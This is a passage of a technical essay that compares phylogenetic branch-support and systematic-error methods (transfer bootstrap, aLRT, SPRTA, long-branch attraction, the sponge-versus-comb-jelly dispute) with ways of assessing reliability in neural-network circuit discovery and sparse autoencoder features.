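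The other is to ask how large an edge's effect is instead of whether the edge belongs to the true circuit. An edge's average effect over a stated population of prompts either exceeds 0.03 or doesn't, and more patching would reveal which. In the earlier example with ten templates, the estimated effect was 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.032. If every effect size was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that the true average exceeds 0.03 is about 73%, which matches the inclusion frequency from resampling templates. Most edges have almost no effect, so a realistic prior would lower that probability. The analyst could estimate such a prior from the scores of the other 32,490 edges.

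## Partial matches and comparisons with the nearest rival

Bootstrap percentages and clade posteriors count only exact matches. A tree that keeps 199 of a clade's 200 members together therefore counts the same as one that scatters them. In large trees, a few rogue taxa, whose positions are unstable, can make many sound groups look doubtful. To address this, biologists either give near matches partial credit or compare each part of the tree with its closest rivals.

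### How one taxon lowers support across a tree

Suppose that, in a tree of 100 species, species x and y form a pair inside clades of three, ten and 40 species. In 40 of 100 bootstrap replicates, x stays there. In the other 60, it joins a distant species outside all these clades. The relationships among the other 99 species are the same in every replicate. Even so, all four clades have bootstrap support of only 40%, and clades around x's other position lose support too, because they gain a member when x moves.

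*Renewing Felsenstein's phylogenetic bootstrap in the era of big data* (Lemoine, Domelevo Entfellner and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes of such instability, including errors in sequences and recombination, in which one genome combines pieces from two ancestors. The standard remedy is to delete the rogue taxa and repeat the analysis. Lemoine and colleagues tried this on trees of 1,449 mammals inferred from a single protein. A rogue-detection program flagged eight species for one tree-building method and three for another, but deleting them did not increase the number of branches with support above 70%. Hundreds of other species also changed position to some extent.

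### Credit for near matches

Their alternative, the transfer bootstrap, uses the same replicates but measures how nearly each one reproduces a branch. Let *p* be the number of taxa on the smaller side of branch *b*. For each replicate, the program finds the branch whose split is most like that of *b* and counts how many taxa would have to change sides to make the two splits identical. This count is never more than *p* − 1, because every tree has a branch leading to each single taxon, and moving the other *p* − 1 taxa next to that one always recreates the split. If φ is the average count over all replicates, the support is

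$$\text{TBE}(b)=1-\frac{\phi}{p-1}$$

In the example, x has to move back in 60 of 100 replicates, so φ is 0.6 for all four clades.

| Clade size, *p* | Bootstrap support | Transfer support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 93% |
| 40 | 40% | 98% |

When a pair loses a member, no partial match remains to be credited, so the two measures agree for pairs. For larger clades, transfer support mostly reflects the members that stay together. *Distribution and asymptotic behavior of the phylogenetic transfer distance* proves that, despite the partial credit, transfer support is close to zero when the replicates contain no information about the branch and there are many taxa.

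The difference can be extreme in real data. In a tree of 9,147 HIV sequences, the clade for subtype B had bootstrap support of 3% and transfer support of 99%. With 3,559 members in the clade, this means that about 36 sequences were on the wrong side in each replicate, on average. The clade contains every subtype B sequence plus two apparent recombinants. Lemoine and colleagues point out that both numbers are therefore probably right, since the exact clade is wrong but a nearly identical one is correct.

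Transfer support is never lower than the bootstrap support from the same replicates, and it is not the probability that the clade is real, so Hillis and Bull's evidence for the 70% rule doesn't apply to it. Lemoine and colleagues still suggest 70% as a starting point, because few branches with transfer support above 70% seriously contradicted the true tree in their simulations.

High transfer support for a clade is also weak evidence that any particular member belongs in it. In the mammal tree, the clade of monkeys and apes had strong transfer support even though it also contained a rat and a jackal. The rat moved to the other side of the branch in 659 of 1,000 replicates, so the method flagged it as a rogue. The jackal's position hardly changed because its incomplete sequence happened to resemble the monkeys' sequences, and no amount of resampling would have exposed that mistake.

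### Comparing a branch with its two neighbours

Every internal branch connects four subtrees, and there are three ways to pair them, just as there are three ways to pair four apes. The approximate likelihood-ratio test (aLRT), which Anisimova and Gascuel (2006) proposed in *Approximate Likelihood-Ratio Test for Branches*, compares the best of the three arrangements with the second best. If their log-likelihoods are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the test statistic is

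$$2(\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

The null hypothesis is that the branch has zero length. To reject it at the 5% level, the statistic must exceed 4.53, so the best arrangement must make the data about 10 times as probable as the second best. The 1% level requires 7.36, or a factor of about 40. These thresholds are stricter than they would be for a branch chosen in advance, because the best of the three arrangements is chosen using the same data. They don't correct for a biologist's decision to focus on one striking branch in a large tree.

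In the six-site ape alignment, the data were 225 times as probable on the human–chimpanzee tree as on the next best tree. The statistic is therefore 10.8, which is above the 1% threshold, though the theory behind that threshold assumes far more than six sites.

Anisimova, Gil and colleagues (2011), in *Survey of Branch Support Methods Demonstrates Accuracy, Power, and Robustness*, converted the same comparison into a probability. Their measure, aBayes, gives the three arrangements equal priors and divides the likelihood of the best by the sum of all three:

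$$\text{aBayes}(b)=\frac{L_1}{L_1+L_2+L_3}$$

For the apes this gives 99.5%, the same as the posterior calculated earlier, because with four taxa the three arrangements are the only possible trees. The aLRT and aBayes scales are easy to confuse, but a branch that just passes the aLRT at the 5% level has an aBayes support of 83% to 91%, depending on how poorly the third arrangement fits.

Both measures take little extra time, because the program only has to readjust the lengths of the five branches nearest the comparison. Rogue taxa also have little effect on the result, because the four subtrees stay intact even when a species' position inside one of them is uncertain.

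A drawback of both measures is that they depend on the model of evolution. In Anisimova and colleagues' simulations, both were accurate and detected more true branches than the other methods when the model was moderately wrong. When it was badly wrong, they supported too many false branches, as did Bayesian posteriors. For such data, Anisimova and colleagues recommend a variant called SH-aLRT, which resamples the contributions of individual sites to the three log-likelihoods.

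### Where a lineage arose

Two rivals may be far too few. In an outbreak with millions of nearly identical genomes, a lineage could plausibly have arisen in many places, most of them not next to its position in the best tree. SPRTA, the method De Maio and colleagues developed for such data, cuts off the whole subtree below branch *b* and reattaches it at other points. Its name comes from this operation, subtree pruning and regrafting. Each reattachment gives a tree $T_i^b$, and the original tree *T* is one of the $I_b$ trees in the sum:

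$$\text{SPRTA}(b)=\frac{P(D\mid T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{I_b}P(D\mid T_i^b)}$$

For example, one SARS-CoV-2 genome had two plausible positions, and the data were about four times as probable with the first as with the second. SPRTA support is 80.5% for the first and 19.5% for the second. To save time, the program ignores positions that make the data less than about 1/30,000 as probable as the original position does.

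The formula looks like that for aBayes with a longer list of rivals, but here the score estimates the probability that the subtree's ancestor evolved from the genome at the other end of the branch. It cannot show whether the subtree's members form a clade, because the subtree stays intact in every rival tree. Epidemiologists usually care more about ancestry than about clades, because they want to know which variant gave rise to another.

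De Maio and colleagues tested SPRTA on simulated genomes with known histories. Mean support was typically 98–99% for correctly inferred mutations and 85–90% for wrong ones. Other methods gave both kinds about equal support, but they were designed to assess clades, which this test didn't measure. SPRTA can therefore help separate correct mutations from wrong ones. But these averages don't show that mutations with 90% support are correct 90% of the time, and a wrong mutation with typical support would still pass a threshold of 80%.

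SPRTA took seven and a half hours on one processor core to assess a tree of 2,072,111 SARS-CoV-2 genomes, which had taken about ten days to build on 14 cores. Of about 1.8 million inferred mutations, 7% had support below 50%. One large lineage, BA.2.13, had two possible origins with support of 54% and 46%.

In a more extreme case, a branch leading to more than 163,000 genomes of the Delta variant had support of only 7.6%. One site in these genomes seems to mutate so readily that the lineage could have arisen in many places on the tree. The most likely alternative had support of 5.0%, and if it had been the only rival considered, the original branch would have had support of 60%. This kind of support therefore depends heavily on whether the list of rivals is complete.

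A broader question may have a firm answer even when support for an exact position is weak. One incomplete genome had six equally likely positions, each with support of about 17%. The best tree happened to place it in lineage BQ.1, but the other five positions were all in BQ.1.1, so the genome more probably belonged to BQ.1.1, with combined support of about 83%.

SPRTA also holds the rest of the tree fixed and moves one subtree at a time, so it misses any rival history that requires moving two subtrees together. If a subtree wrongly combines two unrelated lineages, SPRTA can still give high support for the subtree's origin, because all the rivals it compares contain the same error.

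### Partial matches for circuits

Attention heads and MLP blocks keep the same names across circuits, as taxa do across trees. An unstable edge has a low inclusion frequency but doesn't directly affect the frequencies of other edges, so rogue edges are mostly a problem for larger units such as pathways. If a pathway has ten edges that each appear independently in 95% of runs, the complete pathway appears in only about 60% of them.

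By analogy with the transfer bootstrap, researchers could report the average share of the pathway recovered, here 95%. This measure is riskier for pathways than for clades, because losing a single edge may stop a pathway from carrying any signal, whereas a clade is still nearly right without one of its members. Researchers would also have to test how well the recovered parts work.

Circuits made of learned features raise a harder problem, because their nodes have no fixed names. Such features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature's encoder vector determines when it is active, and its decoder vector is the direction it contributes. Training starts from random weights, so feature 500 in one run is normally unrelated to feature 500 in another. Researchers must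 match features across runs before they can count how often each one recurs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired features across autoencoders twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

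By this rule, two autoencoders for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in the other run was unrelated. A researcher who trained only the other autoencoder might never have found it. Overlap also depended on the autoencoder's design and was lower for larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

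### Features that recur only as a group

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They estimated each feature's inclusion frequency by counting how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average frequency was about 75%. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in no more than 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which came from other models and larger dictionaries.

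Removing the unstable features damaged the network's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. But the unstable features weren't simply noise, because as a group they occupied much the same region of the network's activity in every run, although their individual directions differed.

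Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. The 20 in the plane had a recurrence of only about 25%, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. Under exact matching, the plane would seem to contain nothing reliable, but support for the plane as a whole would be much higher. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

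They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred across seeds, yet automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well. Checking for recurrence therefore revealed a failure that plausible descriptions would have hidden.

### How much the matching rule matters

The same pair of autoencoders can look similar or almost unrelated, depending on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This table shows results for two autoencoder designs, BatchTopK and ReLU, on the model Gemma-2-2B. The loose rule requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings give the same partner, while the strict rule also requires a similarity of 0.7 for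 both vectors.

| Design | Training tokens | Matched, loose rule | Matched, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The strict rule is more credible here. One pair that passes only the loose rule matches a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting. Ghosh and colleagues also list the index numbers of three matched pairs, and in two of them the number is the same in both autoencoders. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably started from the same random weights, which would inflate the figures under the loose rule.

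Even the strict rule allows fairly loose matches. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so feature A can match B, and B can match C, while A and C are at right angles. Taxon names don't have this problem. If researchers merge features from many runs by chaining matches, they may count unrelated features as one.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the network's activity about as well as the reference, even though most BatchTopK features failed the strict rule. So good reconstruction is no evidence that individual features will recur.

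For circuits, uncertainty about features limits the support an edge can have. If the features at its two ends recur independently, each in 75% of runs, both are present in about 56% of runs. The edge's inclusion frequency cannot exceed 56%, even if the edge appears whenever both features do. A report would be more informative if it stated the matching rule and gave separate figures for how often both features recur and how often the edge appears when they do.

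### Testing circuits against random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is the closest precedent for comparing circuits with rivals. It tested six published circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from short programs, so the true mechanism was known. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained networks, for indirect object identification, the greater-than task, Python documentation and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text).

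Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full network.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To see how much an irrelevant edge matters, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

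The compiled circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the other two failed all three. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the indirect object identification circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. A circuit passes when the test finds no significant problem, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real problems. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that was slightly better than the network on half of the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass.

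A more lenient test compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than beat even random circuits containing 90% of the network. These large random circuits are weaker competitors than their size suggests, because a random 90% of the network's edges would leave out about 96 of the 963 edges in the indirect object identification circuit. Beating random circuits shows that a circuit is not arbitrary, but the aLRT sets a much harder standard by comparing a branch with the second-best arrangement.

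Later studies found stronger rivals. For example, Geng and colleagues found circuits that outscored known mechanisms. Chen and colleagues came closest to looking for the nearest rival by searching for nearly disjoint circuits.

### Setting an edge against its best substitute

The same idea could work for single edges, although what follows is a proposal and not an established method. Let err(*C*) be the average difference between the outputs of circuit *C* and the full network. The researcher removes edge *e*, tries each possible substitute *e′* from outside the circuit, and records how much worse the best replacement is:

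$$R(e)=\min_{e'\notin C}\text{err}(C-e+e')-\text{err}(C)$$

This can give a very different ranking from simply deleting edges. Here are two invented edges from a circuit with an error of 0.05.

| Edge | Error after removal | Error with best substitute | Increase on removal | *R*(*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

There is little reason to prefer the circuit with edge P, because another edge works almost as well in its place. Deletion still makes P look better supported than edge Q, because the circuit fails without P. The interchangeable heads described earlier would give the same pattern. Q contributes less than P, but no other edge can replace it. If all the good substitutes for P came from the same attention head as P, a claim about the head would be safer than a claim about the edge, just as the viral genome's lineage was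 clearer than its exact position.

The researcher should choose the substitute on one set of prompts and measure *R*(*e*) on another, because the best of thousands of candidates will have scored well partly by chance. Resampling whole templates would then show whether a difference of 0.01 is larger than sampling noise. Converting the errors into a probability, as SPRTA does with likelihoods, would be a mistake because the result would depend on the same arbitrary noise level σ as a circuit posterior.

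For a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small, trying every substitute for each edge would take about 6.5 billion runs on 1,000 prompts, because each edge has about 32,300 candidates. A shortlist of 20 candidates per edge reduces this to 4 million. The shortlist should be based on scores calculated after removing *e*, because a backup component might do very little while the main one is working.

The network may use an edge even if its *R*(*e*) is low, because it may use both that edge and its substitute. Patching the intact network is still necessary to find out which of them it uses. The score also takes the rest of the circuit as given, as SPRTA does with the rest of the tree. Replacing one edge at a time would not reveal a completely different circuit that works just as well.

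## How a wrong structure can get full support

Resampling shows how much a result varies because the data are limited. This sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic error comes from the method, for example from a false assumption about how DNA changes, and more data do not reduce it. They make the wrong answer look more certain, because the result varies less at random. In *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models*, Chen, Kenney and colleagues (2019) recommend longer sequences when bootstrap support is weak and a better model when the current one doesn't fit. They warn that a large data set and a wrong model can together give strong bootstrap support to a biased conclusion.

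### Long-branch attraction on four taxa

The best-known systematic error in phylogenetics is long-branch attraction, in which fast-evolving lineages group together because they independently underwent the same changes. Felsenstein showed in 1978 that it can make parsimony converge on the wrong tree.

Suppose four taxa have a true tree that pairs A with B and C with D, and each character has two states, 0 and 1. A and C have evolved quickly, so a character has a 25% chance of differing between the two ends of either of their branches. The chance is 5% on the branches to B and D and on the internal branch.

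A character helps parsimony choose a tree only if two taxa have one state and two have the other. Evidence for the true pairing comes mainly from changes on the internal branch, which have a 5% chance. But if a character changes on both long branches, A and C share one state while B and D keep the other. This coincidence is more likely, with a chance of 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. After allowing for every combination of changes, 4.2% of characters support pairing A with B, 5.6% support A with C, and 2.0% support A with D.

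If *p* is the chance of a difference on each long branch and *q* is the chance on each of the other three, the share of characters supporting the false pairing exceeds the share supporting the true one by

$$(1-2q)\left[p^2-q(1-q)\right]$$

Parsimony therefore converges on the wrong tree whenever *p*² is greater than *q*(1 − *q*). In the example, the excess is 1.35% of characters. The table shows how this affects bootstrap support in a typical data set.

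| Characters | Supporting A with B (true) | Supporting A with C (false) | Bootstrap support for A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 28 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 56 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 85 | 112 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 423 | 558 | over 99.99% |

The bootstrap can't correct the error because it resamples an alignment in which the false pattern is more common. With 500 characters, the false pairing leads by about seven characters, and some replicates reverse that lead by chance. With 10,000, the lead is 135, and almost no replicates reverse it.

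Maximum likelihood can avoid this because it estimates the branch lengths, so it treats a match between two long branches as weak evidence that they are related. But the estimates depend on the model. In *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, Kolaczkowski and Thornton analysed a protein from a microsporidian, a fast-evolving parasite related to fungi. A standard model placed it near the archaea, the distant relatives used to root the tree. With a model that lets a site's rate differ between lineages, maximum likelihood placed it with the fungi, with strong support.

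### The same bias in Bayesian analysis

Bayesian analysis of the same protein kept the microsporidian in the wrong place even with the better model. Kolaczkowski and Thornton argued that this weakness is general and that Bayesian methods suffer from long-branch attraction even when the model is correct.

The simplest test used DNA simulated on a star tree with two long and two short branches, so no pairing was correct. Maximum likelihood chose each of the three pairings equally often. With sequences of moderate length, Bayesian analysis paired the two long branches in over 70% of the data sets, with an average posterior probability of about 60%, and the bias grew as the sequences got longer. With more complicated models, which were also correct, Bayesian analysis chose that pairing nearly every time.

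They traced the bias to Bayesian analysis averaging over possible lengths of the internal branch. At the true length of zero, all three trees fit equally well. At any greater length, a chance match between the long branches is more probable on the tree that pairs them, so averaging over those lengths favours that tree. Maximum likelihood avoids this bias because it doesn't average over branch lengths.

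Kolaczkowski and Thornton also suggested that Bayesian analysis might converge on the wrong tree when the true tree is fully resolved. Steel (2010), in *Consistency of Bayesian inference of resolved phylogenetic trees*, proved that it doesn't, as long as the model is correct, the prior rules out no tree or branch length, and different trees predict measurably different data. Averaging over wrong branch lengths weakens the evidence for the true tree by a fixed amount, while that evidence grows in proportion to the number of sites. Steel notes that they had by then stepped back from the suggestion in a correction.

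One of their examples seems to contain the mistake. It has two possible trees, each with eight sets of branch lengths, and all 16 combinations are equally probable beforehand. They generated ideal data from each combination, with every site pattern at exactly its expected frequency, and reported that the wrong tree got a posterior probability above 99% in half the cases. That is impossible because no combination can fit ideal data better than the one that produced them. The eight combinations with the wrong tree can therefore outweigh the true one by at most eight to one, which gives the wrong tree a posterior of 89%. They appear to have averaged over branch lengths separately for each site pattern, whereas a proper analysis averages the likelihood of the whole alignment.

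Steel's proof covers only resolved trees, so it doesn't affect the star-tree results. Another of their simulations shows that errors can cancel out, leaving posteriors calibrated overall. They drew trees at random from the prior and sorted the results by branch arrangement. Bayesian analysis made more errors than maximum likelihood when the long branches were on opposite sides of the internal branch, and fewer when they were on the same side.

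### Sponges or comb jellies

For most of the twentieth century, biologists assumed that sponges were the first lineage to separate from all other animals. In 2008, a study of 150 genes from 77 species placed comb jellies first instead. Comb jellies have nerves and muscles, which sponges lack, so the branching order bears on whether those tissues evolved more than once or disappeared in some lineages.

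Both answers have since received nearly total support. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes* (2023) used the presence and absence of genes and found a posterior probability of 0.99 for sponges first. *Evidence for sponges as sister to all other animals from partitioned phylogenomics* (2021) attributed the comb-jellies-first result to poorly fitting models and described it as "wholly rejected". Other groups had found strong support for comb jellies first using large alignments. *Revisiting metazoan phylogeny with genomic sampling of all phyla* (2019) noted the "contrasting strong support", assembled a more balanced data set and found no particular support for either answer.

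The true signal is very weak. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026), the first two splits may have been less than five million years apart, and more than 600 million years of later changes have obscured whatever evolved between them. The tree therefore has a short internal branch surrounded by long ones, as in the four-taxon example. Comb jellies evolve fast, so long-branch attraction could pull them towards the distant relatives at the root. Kapli and Telford's *Topology-dependent asymmetry in systematic errors affects phylogenetic placement of Ctenophora and Xenacoelomorpha* (2020) found that analyses affected by systematic error strongly supported comb jellies first but not sponges first. This makes support for comb jellies first less convincing, although a better model doesn't reliably favour sponges first. *Improving Orthologous Signal and Model Fit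 in Datasets Addressing the Root* (2023) removed unsuitable genes from five data sets and reanalysed them with one of the most flexible models available. In two of the five, the root moved from one lineage to the other.

In November 2025, Steenwyk and King tried to settle whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first from all other animals. Their paper, *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, reports 785 tests on new and published data sets. They scored each gene by two methods, kept the genes on which the methods agreed, and counted how many favoured each answer. In their main data set, 82 genes favoured sponges and 6 favoured comb jellies.

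*Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root* found that 45 of the 82 genes contained no information about whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first, because they lacked sequences from comb jellies, from non-animals or from both. One of the scoring methods split each gene's tree into sets of four species and compared them with two simplified reference trees. Sets with two sponges and two other animals contain no information about the root, but they could match the sponge tree and never the comb jelly tree. Sets with two comb jellies could have offset this bias, but the data had 29 sponges and only 13 comb jellies, which gives 406 possible pairs of sponges and 78 of comb jellies.

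The other scoring method had a separate error. Steenwyk and King had given the software partly unresolved trees when it needed fully resolved ones. This produced log-likelihood differences in the hundreds or thousands for single genes, when most should be below 10. After Dunn and colleagues corrected both errors, 174 genes favoured sponges and 370 favoured comb jellies.

If genes were equally likely to favour either answer, splits as uneven as 82 to 6 and 174 to 370 would each have a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. Both results can be highly significant in opposite directions because a significance test on the counts accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the scoring is correct.

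Steenwyk and King agreed that their results were unreliable and asked for a retraction, which *Science* published on 5 February 2026. The notice, Thorp's *Retraction of Research Article "Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root"* (2026), cites both errors. The corrected count doesn't settle the dispute, because correcting the scores doesn't address long-branch attraction. Chromosome data haven't settled it either. A 2023 study found chromosome fusions that sponges share with other animals but comb jellies lack, but *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (2025) disputes the statistical test behind that conclusion. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, write that every new data set could support either tree, depending on the choice of species and model, and that the discussion is far from closed.

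### How circuits can go wrong in the same way

Circuit methods can make systematic errors too, and resampling prompts won't reveal them. The three examples below are invented.

Some interventions push a network's activity outside its normal range. Suppose a component adds nearly the same signal on every prompt, and later layers depend on that signal. Patching in the component's activity from "The books on the table" changes nothing, because the signal is the same for singular and plural. Setting the component's activity to zero disrupts the later layers and lowers the measured quantity from 0.70 to 0.20 on every prompt. The component then gets an inclusion frequency of 100%. It affects the output but carries no information about whether the subject is singular, so a claim that it is part of the verb-agreement mechanism would be false.

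A metric can also favour some components over others, as the sponge scores did. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges in the usual graph, and one in the last layer has two. Suppose a researcher ranks heads by the total size of their edges' effects, and the approximation is off by 0.001 on every edge. A first-layer head that does nothing would score 0.41 from these errors alone, so it would rank above a last-layer head with a real effect of 0.20 in every replicate.

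An approximation can also be wrong in the same direction on every prompt. Methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) estimate an edge's effect from gradients, so they underestimate the effect if the output hardly responds to small changes in a signal but responds strongly to large ones. Suppose the cutoff for inclusion is 0.03, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. One edge has a true effect of 0.02, which the method overestimates as 0.035. Another has a true effect of 0.04, which it underestimates as 0.025. With 1,000 prompts, bootstrap resamples would typically include the first edge about 94% of the time and the second about 6%, and adding prompts would push these frequencies toward 100% and 0%.

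| Prompts | Edge that should be excluded | Edge that should be included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With 100 prompts, the researcher can see that both edges are doubtful, but with 10,000 the method gives the wrong answer about both and shows no uncertainty. Researchers can detect this particular error by patching a random sample of edges exactly and comparing the results with the approximate scores.

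### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Similarly, if none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 1,600 false positives.

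Méloux and colleagues collect reports of similar results from networks with random weights. They cover five kinds of method:

- Feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly determined the output.
- Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity.
- Sparse autoencoders.
- Circuit discovery.
- Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

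They propose running the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. Let *T* be any measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. If the researcher analyses *B* random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with } T \text{ at least as high as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

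They tried this on probes, with 100 random networks for each test. One set of probes judged whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activity of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. Random layers preserve much of the information already in the words, so a probe can succeed without the network having computed anything useful.

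The third test asked whether Pythia 160M represents where places are. This time, the researchers kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word representations explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers explained 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical information beyond what was in the word representations.

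The same test could apply to a whole circuit, but testing single edges is harder because a standard correction for 32,491 tests would require about 650,000 random networks. Researchers could instead record only the highest edge score in each random network and check whether a real edge's score exceeds nearly all of those. They would also need a measure of fit that doesn't divide by the network's performance, because a random network can't do the task and the resulting score could take almost any value.

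Passing the test rules out only the alternative the researcher chose. Méloux and colleagues suggest several besides full randomisation, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the network. They call correcting dead-salmon results a low bar. The component in the zeroing example would probably pass a comparison with a random network, because a random network has no later layers that have learned to depend on a constant signal. The edge would look significant even though the claim about verb agreement was false.

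### Calibration on known answers

The more direct check is to apply a method where the answer is already known. Biologists have used both simulated sequences and real ones with a known history. To create Hillis and Bull's laboratory phylogeny, researchers grew a bacteria-infecting virus in separate lines, split the lines repeatedly, and recorded each split.

Simulations can also show which of two rival trees a method is more likely to produce by mistake. *Acoelomorph flatworm monophyly is a long-branch attraction artefact* (2024) did this for a dispute about some simple marine worms. It simulated 100 alignments of 25,000 sites on each tree, using a complex model, and analysed them with a simpler one. If the method often returned the first tree when the second was true, but never the reverse, finding the first tree in real data would be weak evidence for it. Here the method nearly always recovered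 the right tree. The few errors all favoured the same tree, but they were too rare to show a clear bias.

Simulation-based calibration is a stricter version for Bayesian software. The researcher draws a value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the analysis and records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. A recent extension starts from values drawn from the posterior of a real data set, so the test covers the conditions in which the software is actually used. Benedict King's *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* (2026) was the first to apply this extension to phylogenetic dating, which estimates when lineages split. The dating methods he tested were well calibrated for Indo-European languages and horseflies.

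These tests check only the software, because the simulated data come from the same model that the program assumes. A program would pass even if real evolution worked differently. King also kept the topology fixed, so his results don't apply to clade support. To find a fault like long-branch attraction, researchers have to simulate data that violate the program's assumptions in a way that real data might.

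Biologists can also check a model directly against real data. Chen, Kenney and colleagues developed a test that sorts site patterns into bins (35 for four taxa) and compares the number of sites in each bin with the number the fitted model predicts. In real data, the test could reject even the most complex standard DNA model. When the test rejects a model, high support for the tree may not mean much, although the tree could still be correct.

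### Calibrating support for edges

For circuits, researchers get known answers by planting a mechanism in a network. *InterpBench* trains each network so that swapping activity at chosen components changes the output as a known algorithm predicts, and components outside the circuit have no influence. MIB, the benchmark used in the 2025 competition described earlier, also includes a network with a known circuit and scores methods by how well they rank its true edges above the others.

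A good ranking isn't calibration. If every true edge has an inclusion frequency of 60% and every false one has 50%, the ranking is perfect, but the percentages are badly wrong as probabilities. An experiment to measure calibration could go as follows:

1. Take many networks with planted circuits.
2. Resample the prompts for each network, by whole templates where there are enough, and calculate every edge's inclusion frequency.
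3. Group the edges by frequency, for example 50–70%, 70–90% and above 90%, and count the share of each group that belongs to the planted circuit.
4. Repeat this with ten times as many prompts.
5. Repeat everything with a deliberately unsuitable intervention, such as zeroing.

The fourth step separates sampling error from systematic error. As prompts are added, false edges should leave the top group if there is only sampling error, but some will enter it if there is systematic error. For the fifth step, suppose a network has a planted circuit of 40 edges and another 20 edges that carry a constant signal. Patching might give full support to only the 40, while zeroing gives full support to all 60. Under zeroing, only 67% of the edges with full support would then be real, and the inclusion frequencies would not distinguish them from the false ones.

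The experiment needs many networks, because edges in the same network tend to share errors. Results should also be reported separately for different kinds of edge, such as those from early and late layers, because errors in opposite directions could cancel in the overall figures, as they did in Kolaczkowski and Thornton's simulations.

### How far planted circuits resemble learned ones

A good result on planted circuits might not carry over to networks that learned their own mechanisms. *InterpBench*'s training suppresses the influence of everything outside the circuit, so an edge is either in the circuit or outside it. In an ordinary network, many edges have small effects and some act as backups for others. Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast between compiled and learned circuits.

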